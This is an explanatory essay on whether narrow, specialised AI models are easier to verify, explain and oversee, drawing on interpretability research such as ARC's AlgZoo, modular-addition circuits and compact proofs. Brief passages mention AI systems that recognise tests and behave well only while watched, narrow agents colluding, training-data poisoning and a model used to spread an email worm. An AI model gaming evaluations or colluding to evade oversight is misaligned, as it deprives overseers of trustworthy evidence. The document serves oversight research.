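# Are narrow, specialised AI models easier to verify and oversee?

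## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A narrow AI model is trained or restricted to do a single task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein, matching two photographs of a face or scoring a loan application. A general-purpose model attempts any task that a user can put into words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI by the variety of its tasks, and most recent writing on AI safety concerns models of that kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Narrow models are still widely used, however. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 report, lists medicine, advertising and banking among the fields that rely on them, and adds that they can pose significant risks.

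Many researchers, companies and policy writers believe that narrow models are easier to check than general-purpose ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) puts the belief in its usual form, that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically" or "be easier to verify properties of". The paper gives this as a reason for its experiments, not as a finding. An older version appears in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed many bounded AI services in place of one agent that does everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues at length that specialists perform better at their own task, which may be right but is a separate question from whether anyone can check them.

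The belief also appears in company strategy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described his Microsoft superintelligence team's plan to build a series of systems that each far exceed people within one domain, instead of a single unlimited system. He wrote that such systems pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges", using "containment" to mean securing and controlling a system and "alignment" to mean making it care enough about people not to harm them. He bases this claim on the focus on one domain and the limits on how far a system may act alone, but offers no measurement of either. His main example is MAI-DxO, an "orchestrator" for medical diagnosis, which solved 85% of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. That figure measures skill at diagnosis, and a system can be very good at diagnosis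 but impossible to inspect. An orchestrator also works by directing other models, which may be as broad as any. Suleyman's list of applications includes an AI companion for everyone, to help with learning, work and mental load, which is hard to place in a single domain.

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue for specialised models on security and safety engineering grounds. Part of their case is that a model becomes harder to protect as its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) grows. The leading method for keeping training data private adds a little noise to every parameter at each update, so the total noise grows with the number of parameters. The leading defences against malicious training data look for examples that lie far from the rest, but when a model has very many parameters, honest examples also lie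 far from each other, so a malicious one may not stand out. Breadth makes this worse, because a model built for many tasks needs data from many sources, including untrustworthy websites.

The rest of their case concerns modules. Engineers divide a complex system into parts with stated functions, and can then test each part, or even prove it correct, independently of the others. Their example is SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Because it does only one thing, cryptographers could study it thoroughly for decades, and much software now depends on it. Engineers can also give each part only the access it needs. A model that classifies images doesn't need access to the internet or the keyboard, and an attacker who takes it over can do only the damage that its access allows.

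There is a gap between these two halves because El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if outside users can ask it for only a few tasks, and they accept that such a system may contain trillions of parameters. A system that large would have every weakness they attribute to size. This objection does not apply to the engineering argument, which depends on what a part may do, not on how large it is. They also concede that limited access does not make a part harmless. If a program sends a language model's output directly as email, an attacker can use the model to spread a worm.

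### Why a fixed task should help

The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from research on policing. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) take four concerns that guidance documents raise about any AI tool (accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability) and trace how the ordinary work of building a narrow model makes each one manageable.

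Before developers can train a model to estimate whether a released prisoner will reoffend, they have to decide what counts as a correct answer and collect past cases labelled with those answers. Training then reduces the gap between the model's outputs and the labels. The error rate an auditor wants to know is therefore roughly the quantity the developers were already minimising, and the auditor can compute it on new cases.

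Bias becomes measurable for the same reason. Once there is an error rate, anyone with the data can split it by ethnicity, gender or age and compare. If the error rate is higher for one group, the developers can look for the cause in the training data and reweight or resample the cases. Explanation is harder, because the parameters of most models do not correspond to rules that a person could read. But if a model has a fixed list of inputs and produces a single score, a tester can change one input, hold the others constant, and see how the score changes. This can show, before anyone uses the model, that it relies on some accident of the data. Accountability is helped by the fact that a score or a match probability is a limited contribution to a decision, so a police force can write down which part of the decision is the model's and which is the officer's.

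A risk score is also easier for an officer to review than a general-purpose model's summary of a case file. The officer does not have to redo the calculation, only to judge whether the score makes sense given what the officer knows that was not in the model's inputs. A summary may leave out the one fact that mattered even if every sentence in it is true, and to notice the omission the officer must already know the file or go back and read it. In that case, as Relins and Birks point out, the summary has saved no work. Bias in such text is also hard to count. The model may describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and an error rate would not capture the difference. If the officer asks the model for its reasons, it will produce fluent ones, but research that Relins and Birks cite found that such reasons often do not reflect what determined the output.

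They also make an argument about the cost of building models, which doesn't depend on how the models work internally. Narrow models need labelled data and specialist engineers, so organisations build few of them, and regulators may be able to keep up. A new application of a general-purpose model needs only a prompt. Many organisations also build narrow models for the same task, so what researchers learn about face recognition in one city is of some use in another. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees safety, as the record of narrow AI in criminal justice shows.

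The argument is strong, but it is more about tasks than models, and it rests on reasoning and earlier literature rather than a new experiment. Suppose a police force restricts a large general-purpose model to answering yes or no to whether an emergency call describes a child at risk, then runs it on ten thousand past calls with known outcomes. The force can measure the error rate, split it by neighbourhood, and check whether changing a phrase in a call flips the answer. This provides most of what the fixed task was supposed to provide, even though the model isn't narrow. Relins and Birks would still count this as general-purpose AI, since in their view the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper". Their reasons are that the model keeps the biases from its training, the supplier can change the model and make earlier measurements worthless, and nobody at the force had to look at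 the training data. An assessment of the claim has to distinguish these real problems from the lack of any standard of accuracy.

### What a network consists of

How well anyone can see inside a model depends on what it contains. Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which are simple calculations arranged in layers. The basic unit is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total. In many networks, the neuron passes on zero if the total is negative. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers.

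Here is a network small enough to read in full. Its task is to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. Write *a* and *b* for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Two neurons and an output suffice:

- neuron 1 = max(0, *a* + *b*)
- neuron 2 = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- output = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

With both switches off, both neurons and the output are 0. With one on, neuron 1 gives 1, neuron 2 gives 0, and the output is 1. With both on, the neurons give 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, as it should be. The network has nine parameters: six weights and three constants, two of which are zero.

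A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In this network, neuron 1 represents how many switches are on, and neuron 2 represents whether both are. A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. Here the circuit is the entire network, but in a large model it would be a small part. Interpretability is the study of what a network computes internally and why it gives the outputs it does, which took one paragraph to explain for this network.

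Individual neurons are harder to interpret when a network must represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons must represent three unrelated properties, A, B and C. The network could activate the first neuron for A, the second for B, and both for C. The first neuron then responds to both A and C, so a researcher who studies it alone will find no single meaning. If A and B occur together, the activations are the same as for C, but this causes few errors if it rarely happens. Researchers call this way of representing features superposition. Michaud and colleagues describe it as one of several explanations for the common observation that individual neurons in real networks respond to a wide variety of unrelated inputs.

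The two-switch task is the smallest case of parity, the problem of telling whether the number of ones in a set of positions is odd or even. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a larger version, with 64 positions to read, 4 more to indicate which of the 64 count, and one or two layers of 128 neurons between input and output. The networks have roughly 9,000 parameters with one layer and about 25,000 with two. They are tiny by current standards, but nobody could work through them on paper as above.

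Developers build most specialised models from an existing general-purpose model. In fine-tuning, they train that model further on a smaller and usually narrower set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. This changes the values of the model's parameters but usually not their number, so a fine-tuned radiology model is usually as large as the original and may still be able to do much of what the original could. In distillation, developers instead train a second, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of the first.

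### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who think narrow models are easier to check sometimes disagree about which models are narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts protein structures, as the classic example of a specialised model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, under general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt models of this type to many other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind.

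The word "narrow" covers at least three properties. A model can be small, with few parameters for its time. It can be trained on data from only one domain. And its permitted output can be restricted, so that users can get only one kind of answer or action from it, whatever else it might be able to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explicitly distinguishes limiting a system's competence, by training it on a limited dataset for a specific task, from further limiting the actions open to it, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery apparatus. The three properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

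| System | Size | Training | Permitted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity network of Michaud and colleagues | Tiny | Narrow: strings of ones and zeros | Narrow: odd or even |
| AlphaFold (2021 version) | Far smaller than a leading language model | Narrow: protein data | Narrow: a predicted structure |
| Recommender on a large online platform | Up to trillions of parameters | Narrow: users' past choices | Narrow: a list of items |
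| Small chat model | Small | Broad: text on every subject | Broad: any text |
| Frontier model behind a yes/no interface | Very large | Broad | Narrow: one of two words |

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Behind a yes/no interface, it counts as specialised under El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, which is based on how many tasks users can request. It counts as general-purpose under Relins and Birks' definition, which is based on the underlying model, as is the one in *International AI Safety Report*. Evidence about one kind of system may not hold for another, and this seems more important than settling which definition is correct. If researchers fully explain a parity network, they may have succeeded only because it is small, and the result would then tell us little about a recommender. By contrast, a small chat model has relatively few parameters to examine, but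 users can ask anything of it.

A system with narrow output can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example of a bounded service is translation, which he expects to benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry.

### Four questions

"Easier to verify and oversee" also runs several things together, and they can have different answers for the same model.

To explain a model, people need an account of how its parameters produce its outputs, preferably one good enough to predict what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Small models should be easier to explain, and narrow training should help if it leaves less inside the network to explain. Restricting the output should make no difference, because it doesn't change the network.

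Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. The two-switch network has four possible inputs, so checking all four is a proof. With 64 positions there are about 18 quintillion inputs for each setting of the other four, and a proof would have to cover them all without checking each one. Parity has an exact specification, meaning a precise statement of what the system must do, but many useful tasks do not. El-Mhamdi and colleagues name translation, email drafting and content recommendation as extremely hard to specify, because the full statement would be enormously long or because people would not agree on it. A specialised model for content moderation would face both difficulties, even if it had few parameters.

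Oversight is the ability of people or monitoring tools to notice a system's mistakes and correct them before they do harm. The argument of Relins and Birks applies most directly here. Oversight does not depend on explanation, because a radiologist can see that a model has marked the wrong lung without knowing why it did so. A narrow output should be the property that matters here, although a bare score may give a reviewer very little basis for disagreeing.

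Do the answers carry over to systems made of many such models? Developers increasingly build pipelines, in which models and programs pass outputs to one another to finish a task. In the switch example, feeding the outputs of two such networks into a third gives a correct parity check on four switches, because each network is right on every possible input and gives the next exactly the kind of input it was built for. Models that learn from messy data seldom meet either condition. Relins and Birks hold that if any step uses a general-purpose model, the whole pipeline counts as general-purpose for assurance. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) recommends models of lower complexity for many safety-critical settings, but says that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation", whatever their complexity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that some narrow agents might operate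 safely, but warns that several of them could collude.

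## Attempts to explain very small networks completely

Small size and narrow training do not seem to be enough to make a network fully understandable. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its parameters, released a set of models called *AlgZoo*. The models are narrow in size, training and output: they have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned a single simple task. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not managed to explain the next largest one it has seriously studied, which has 432.

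ARC has spent most of its time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.3, 1.9, −0.5, 1.2, the right answer is the fourth position. The models are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. Write *x* for the number just read and *h* for the list of the neurons' values, which start at zero:

- new *h* = max(0, *A* × old *h* + *B* × *x*)
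- scores = *C* × final *h*

*A*, *B* and *C* are grids of weights, and the model's answer is the position with the highest score. In a model with *d* neurons that reads *n* numbers, *A* has *d* × *d* weights, *B* has *d*, and *C* has *n* × *d*. A model with two neurons that reads two numbers therefore has 10 parameters, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with sixteen neurons and ten numbers has 432.

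### The ten-parameter model

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect version of this model by hand, using only weights of +1 and −1. At each step, neuron 1 adds the new number and neuron 2 subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own old value and adds the other neuron's, and any negative result becomes 0. If the numbers are 3 and then 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step. At the second step, neuron 1 gets −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0, and neuron 2 gets 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. Neuron 2 ends up positive only if the first number was larger, and *C* turns that into a high score for the second position.

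The trained model has the same pattern of signs but less tidy numbers, and it gets about 1 in 13,000 cases wrong. If each pair of inputs is plotted as a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the model's two scores is *a* times the first number minus *b* times the second, where *a* and *b* are positive and depend on the wedge. The model should change its answer exactly on the line where the two numbers are equal. Four of the wedges each lie entirely on one side of that line, and the model is correct throughout them as long as the right one of *a* and *b* is larger. The other two wedges contain the line, so the model would make no errors there only if *a* and *b* were equal. In the trained model they match to about 1 part in 2,048. The model is therefore wrong only in thin slivers beside the line, which take up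 about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000. ARC measured a very similar error rate by running the model.

### What counts as a full explanation

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate because it deduces the model's accuracy from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting the errors. Sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones, and a researcher at ARC describes mechanistic work as refusing to make that assumption about any part of a model. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For a model that has to choose between ten positions, a guess of 10% accuracy counts as a mechanistic estimate even if nobody has looked at the weights.

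One way to grade an estimate is to compare its error with the amount of computation it needs. The wedge calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC's other method, surprise accounting, measures how much of the model's behaviour still looks like luck after someone has explained it. The unit is the bit, the amount of surprise in calling one coin toss correctly.

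ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the method with a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as calling 256 coin tosses correctly in a row, or 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this adds 1 bit to the total but reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, which explains the output completely because "something or its opposite" is always true. Checking this takes another 22 yes-or-no observations about the gates, bringing the total to 23 bits with no surprise remaining.

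For the ten-parameter model, ARC counts about 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the rough size of four of them, 4 for which of *a* and *b* is larger in four wedges, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two. ARC says it fully understands a model if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights. It thinks 40 bits "plausibly" meets this standard because training probably had to make *a* and *b* almost equal. ARC argues this rather than measuring it, so even for ten parameters the claim of full understanding involves some judgement.

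### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter model reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC no longer accepts a check of every region as an adequate explanation here, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much deeper model, a list of them would contain more bits than the weights. ARC instead looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which allow one check to cover several regions. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the model, though it says this is less clear than for the smaller model.

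The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features. One neuron holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Two more each hold the maximum with one particular earlier number left out, minus the latest number. Such quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99% of the time.

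The trained network differs from ARC's design and has only 16 neurons. ARC found simple connections for five of them, but most of the other eleven have dense connections to the rest, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its design. It also had no way to deal with the errors in its approximations, which are larger for the more complex neurons. So ARC knows how to do the task, can build a better network for it, and can describe several parts of the trained one, but still cannot deduce from the weights that the trained network's accuracy is 95.3%.

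ARC published this as an open challenge to find a method that estimates the model's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does for the same amount of computation. It said it would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo models as a major research breakthrough. Keane made some progress on the challenge in the online discussion of AlgZoo. If every input except the largest two is set to zero, the network gets every case right, and once the sequence of active neurons is known, its remaining steps are linear and much easier to analyse. This description is useful, but it relies on watching which neurons are active, so it is still some way from an estimate deduced from weights. Later in 2026, when ARC announced a public contest on related problems, it still described good estimates for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

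ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers, with randomly drawn weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out approximately how each layer changes it, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. These networks have about 330,000 parameters, which makes them hundreds of times larger than the trained network on which ARC failed. The method works because the values inside a random network stay close to a bell-shaped distribution. Training can make particular departures from that distribution important, and the method does not identify which ones to track.

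This suggests that the difficulty comes less from the number of parameters than from what training does to them. The researchers hope to overcome this difficulty by following a network through training and recording structure as it appears. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's performance, provided it has access to the history of how training selected the parameters. If so, someone could work out how often one chess network beats another without having them play. The conjecture doesn't cover how hard such a method would be to find. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50".

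Another, more hopeful explanation for the failure is that few people have tried. ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding very complex ones. Its contest lets competitors use language models, which ARC says are rapidly getting better at such problems. But the contest concerns random networks, and a better method for those would not by itself explain the 432-parameter model. The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

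### Addition on a circle

The best-known success in this area is a network for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 58, then 50 + 20 is 11. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on this task and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *ka*, for a few values of *k*. It then combines the points for *a* and *b* to get the angle *k*(*a* + *b*), and gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This score is highest when *c* is the correct sum. A wrong answer may score nearly as well for one value of *k*, but not for all.

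Nobody designed the network to do this, and the explanation is simple enough to teach, but it was incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the network's MLP layer, where the main combining happens, but not how the layer's neurons turn one into the other.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the training settings or starting weights could lead a network to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same training data. They called the original algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*, which lies at half the angle it needs, and then doubles that angle. Its weakness, which the clock does not share, is that the scores become very small when the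 two points are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle. Some networks learned several solutions in parallel.

Yip and colleagues then explained the layer in pizza-type networks that earlier work had left out. Each of its 512 neurons responds mainly to one value of *k*, with its own offset around the circle. Together the neurons behave like the thin rectangles that students use to approximate the area under a curve, and the formula for that area doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues also found that the networks use values of *k* twice the main ones to compensate when the midpoint is near the centre. To test the account, they used it to calculate a limit on how far the layer's output could be from the ideal on any input, without running every input. The account also held for another 150 transformers.

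These results are mixed evidence for the claim that narrow models are easier to verify. A narrow task does not determine what a network learns, so an explanation of one version of a model may not apply after a developer changes the training settings. But when only the random starting point changed, one explanation covered a large family of networks.

### Proofs that use the explanation

Explanations of this sort can be persuasive but wrong, so researchers need a way to test them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning each explanation into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running a small network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a much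 shorter proof, and a more faithful one should allow a proof that guarantees a higher minimum accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with roughly 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network takes a weighted average of the four inputs. Increasing an input by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average. The network then copies that number to the output.

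With four numbers, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues used the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences they were derived from. This greatly reduces the number of cases to check. To shorten the proof further, they used more of the explanation to replace each group of cases with its worst case.

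| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed (average) | Operations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Replace groups of those with worst cases | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The saving in the second row is a factor of about four million. But the guarantee weakens as the proofs get shorter, and some of the 102 proof strategies guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not understand how the weights produce copying. So the proof had to multiply out the weights.

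They identify the build-up of small errors as the main obstacle. Suppose a researcher replaces each of several weight grids with a simpler version that is almost the same. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, so the final output hardly changes. But unless someone can show why, a proof must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. In one case, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They speculate that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. Deeper networks have more steps at which errors can build up.

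ARC concludes from these experiments that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers to assume that the unexplained parts have no relevant structure until someone finds some, just as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros without being able to prove it. For the same type of network, this approach produced estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, these estimates are best guesses that new information can overturn, so they don't give an overseer a guarantee.

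Compact proofs are still useful as a test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them to grade explanations from any other technique, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the idea to crosscoders, which break the activity of several layers into features, and uses it to measure the error that arises when more than one feature acts on the same neuron.

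Gross and colleagues understood much of a network with about 8,300 parameters, while ARC could not explain one with 432. The two groups did not apply exactly the same standard, but the difference in the tasks seems important. A network can find a maximum with one weighted average, whereas ARC's model updates all its neurons ten times in a row and has to track positions as well as sizes. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network will be to explain, even among networks this small.

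### More than one explanation

A network may also have several explanations that fit equally well. Take the two-switch network, whose neurons compute max(0, *a* + *b*) and max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). One explanation is that it counts the switches that are on, then subtracts two if both are. Another is that it works out "at least one" and subtracts "both", since neuron 1 minus neuron 2 equals 1 whenever at least one switch is on. Both explanations are correct for all four inputs, but they differ if someone replaces the switches with dimmers and sets each to one half. The first predicts an output of 1 because the count is 1, and this matches the network's output. The second predicts 0 because neither switch is fully on.

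In 2025 Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in small networks that compute logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. This matters little if an overseer only wants to predict outputs on inputs that the explanations already cover, but it matters a good deal if the explanation has to hold for unfamiliar inputs.

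Finding a circuit can also take a great deal of computation. Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem for multilayer perceptrons using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work grows with their size. They proved that many versions of it are intractable, including some that ask only for an approximate answer, although some more modest questions are manageable. These results concern the worst case, and the networks that training produces may be easier. A researcher at ARC raises a related worry. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, inspecting them would reveal nothing more than running the network. This applies to narrow models too, so a buyer of one from an untrusted supplier would have the same problem.

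### Whether oversight needs a complete explanation

One could reply that supervising a model doesn't require explaining it completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the "ambitious" pursuit of complete understanding as one of six approaches. Another is "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers look for partial knowledge that helps with a specific safety task.

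The objection is largely right about the 432-parameter model. Testing it on ten thousand random sequences would measure its accuracy to within about half a percentage point, and a few lines of ordinary code could check every answer it gave. Relins and Birks described this advantage of a fixed task. A billion-parameter model doing the same task would have it too, so it does not support the claim that narrow models are easier to understand.

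Complete explanation matters more when failures are rare and serious. Ten thousand tests reveal very little about an error that occurs once in a billion uses, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives this as a reason to look for something better. A partial explanation may not be enough, because the rare failure could come from the unexplained part. Yip and colleagues argue, about a layer that earlier work on modular addition had left out, that gaps in an explanation make it harder to detect unusual behaviour or give strong guarantees. ARC's other reason is that a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. That seems a much weaker concern for a model that can only compare numbers.

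None of this shows that general-purpose models are easier to explain. Language models can also do the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to include how it does them. ARC regards understanding its tiny models as practically a prerequisite for such an explanation. Small narrow networks do have an advantage, but so far researchers have come close to fully explaining only networks with a few dozen parameters, or a few thousand when the task has a simple solution. The specialised models that hospitals, banks and police forces use are generally much larger, and their tasks rarely have a solution that anyone could write down in advance.

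## Interpretability measured across model sizes

Researchers can't fully explain larger models, so they compare models of several sizes on one measure, such as how well people can guess what a neuron responds to. Results for single neurons mostly don't get worse as models grow, as would be expected if small models were generally easier to understand. Larger models usually do worse on measures of how many parts of the model a task involves, or how much of the model's activity an explanation leaves out, but there are enough exceptions to make size an unreliable guide.

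### Guessing what a unit responds to

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) starts from the idea that scale might make vision models easier to interpret. Models trained on more data had begun to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they relied on features that people recognise. Larger models also have more neurons, so they have less need for superposition and can give more features their own neuron. If this idea were right, smaller models would be harder to interpret.

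The study tested nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and has 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. It used 767 units drawn at random from these models. A unit is either one neuron or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in an image. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that hardly activate it, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

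Participants were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between the models. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data had any practical effect, and participants did somewhat worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced the photographs with synthetic images optimised to activate each unit. These helped participants less, and with them the more accurate models seemed harder to interpret.

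The 80% figure makes all these models look more readable than they are. The two new images were the ones that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply, and they fell almost to chance when synthetic images were the guide. The units people understood best in the easy trials were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder trials. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most, which is a small part of what it does.

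Later studies of vision models disagree about the direction of the effect. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six models and found negative correlations, between −0.48 and −0.60, between accuracy on ImageNet and how interpretable people found the models. None was statistically significant, but with only six models even a fairly strong relationship would not be. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found instead that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks (an older design for image models) usually scored lower on automatic measures of how clear a unit's meaning is. It checked these measures against the judgements of more than 200 people. In language models the effect of size may be slight, since *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that making an ordinary network much wider raised a similar score only from 0.565 to 0.667,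 where chance is 0.5.

These studies used different measures, so their disagreement isn't surprising. But none of them gives much evidence that the individual units of a small model are easier to interpret than those of a large one.

### Circuits in larger language models

A label for each unit would not explain how the units work together. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which until 2023 they had mostly found in small language models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. An earlier circuit that the paper cites as an exemplar of this kind of work came from a network with 117 million parameters.

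Lieberum and colleagues studied only one step in how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which is outputting the correct letter once it has computed which answer is right. Language models contain attention heads as well as MLP layers, and each head copies information from earlier words in the text to the current one. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each of these components directly raises the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 of them, or less than 1%, provide 80% of the total increase. To check this, they ran the model on pairs of questions with different correct letters and copied the activity of the 45 components from the first run into the second. In most cases, this was enough to make the model answer the second question with the first question's letter.

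Locating the important parts therefore worked about as well at 70 billion parameters as it had in small models. Working out what the parts compute was less successful. The most interesting heads focus on the correct letter and raise its score, and they seemed to do so with a feature like "the Nth item in a list". Lieberum and colleagues could compress the information these heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without making the heads any worse on ordinary questions. But the explanation was only partly right for other formats. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the heads' effect. With the digits 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla itself was also poor at that version.

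The large version of Chinchilla had no smaller model to serve as a comparison, because the version with 7 billion parameters chose the correct letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the large version managed 68%. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller model failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network to learn. If so, a much smaller model could probably learn it from a narrow set of such questions, but it is unknown whether its circuit would be any cleaner.

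In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by choosing tasks that even small models can do. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models that differ in size but were trained on the same data. One of the four tasks is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The others are to choose a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, and a year later than one already mentioned.

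For the sentence about John and Mary, models from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same algorithm. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score of "John". The smallest of these models lacked one type of head, but the overall algorithm was the same. It also stayed the same during training, even when individual heads stopped performing their function and other heads took over.

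The number of components in a circuit did grow with model size. Tigges and colleagues defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. The correlation between model size and the number of components was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. A larger model thus seems to do the same thing with more parts. This is fairly good news for someone who has to check a large model, because a smaller model from the same family could show them what to look for. But people need large models for harder tasks, and Tigges and colleagues expect that these tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may not follow the same pattern.

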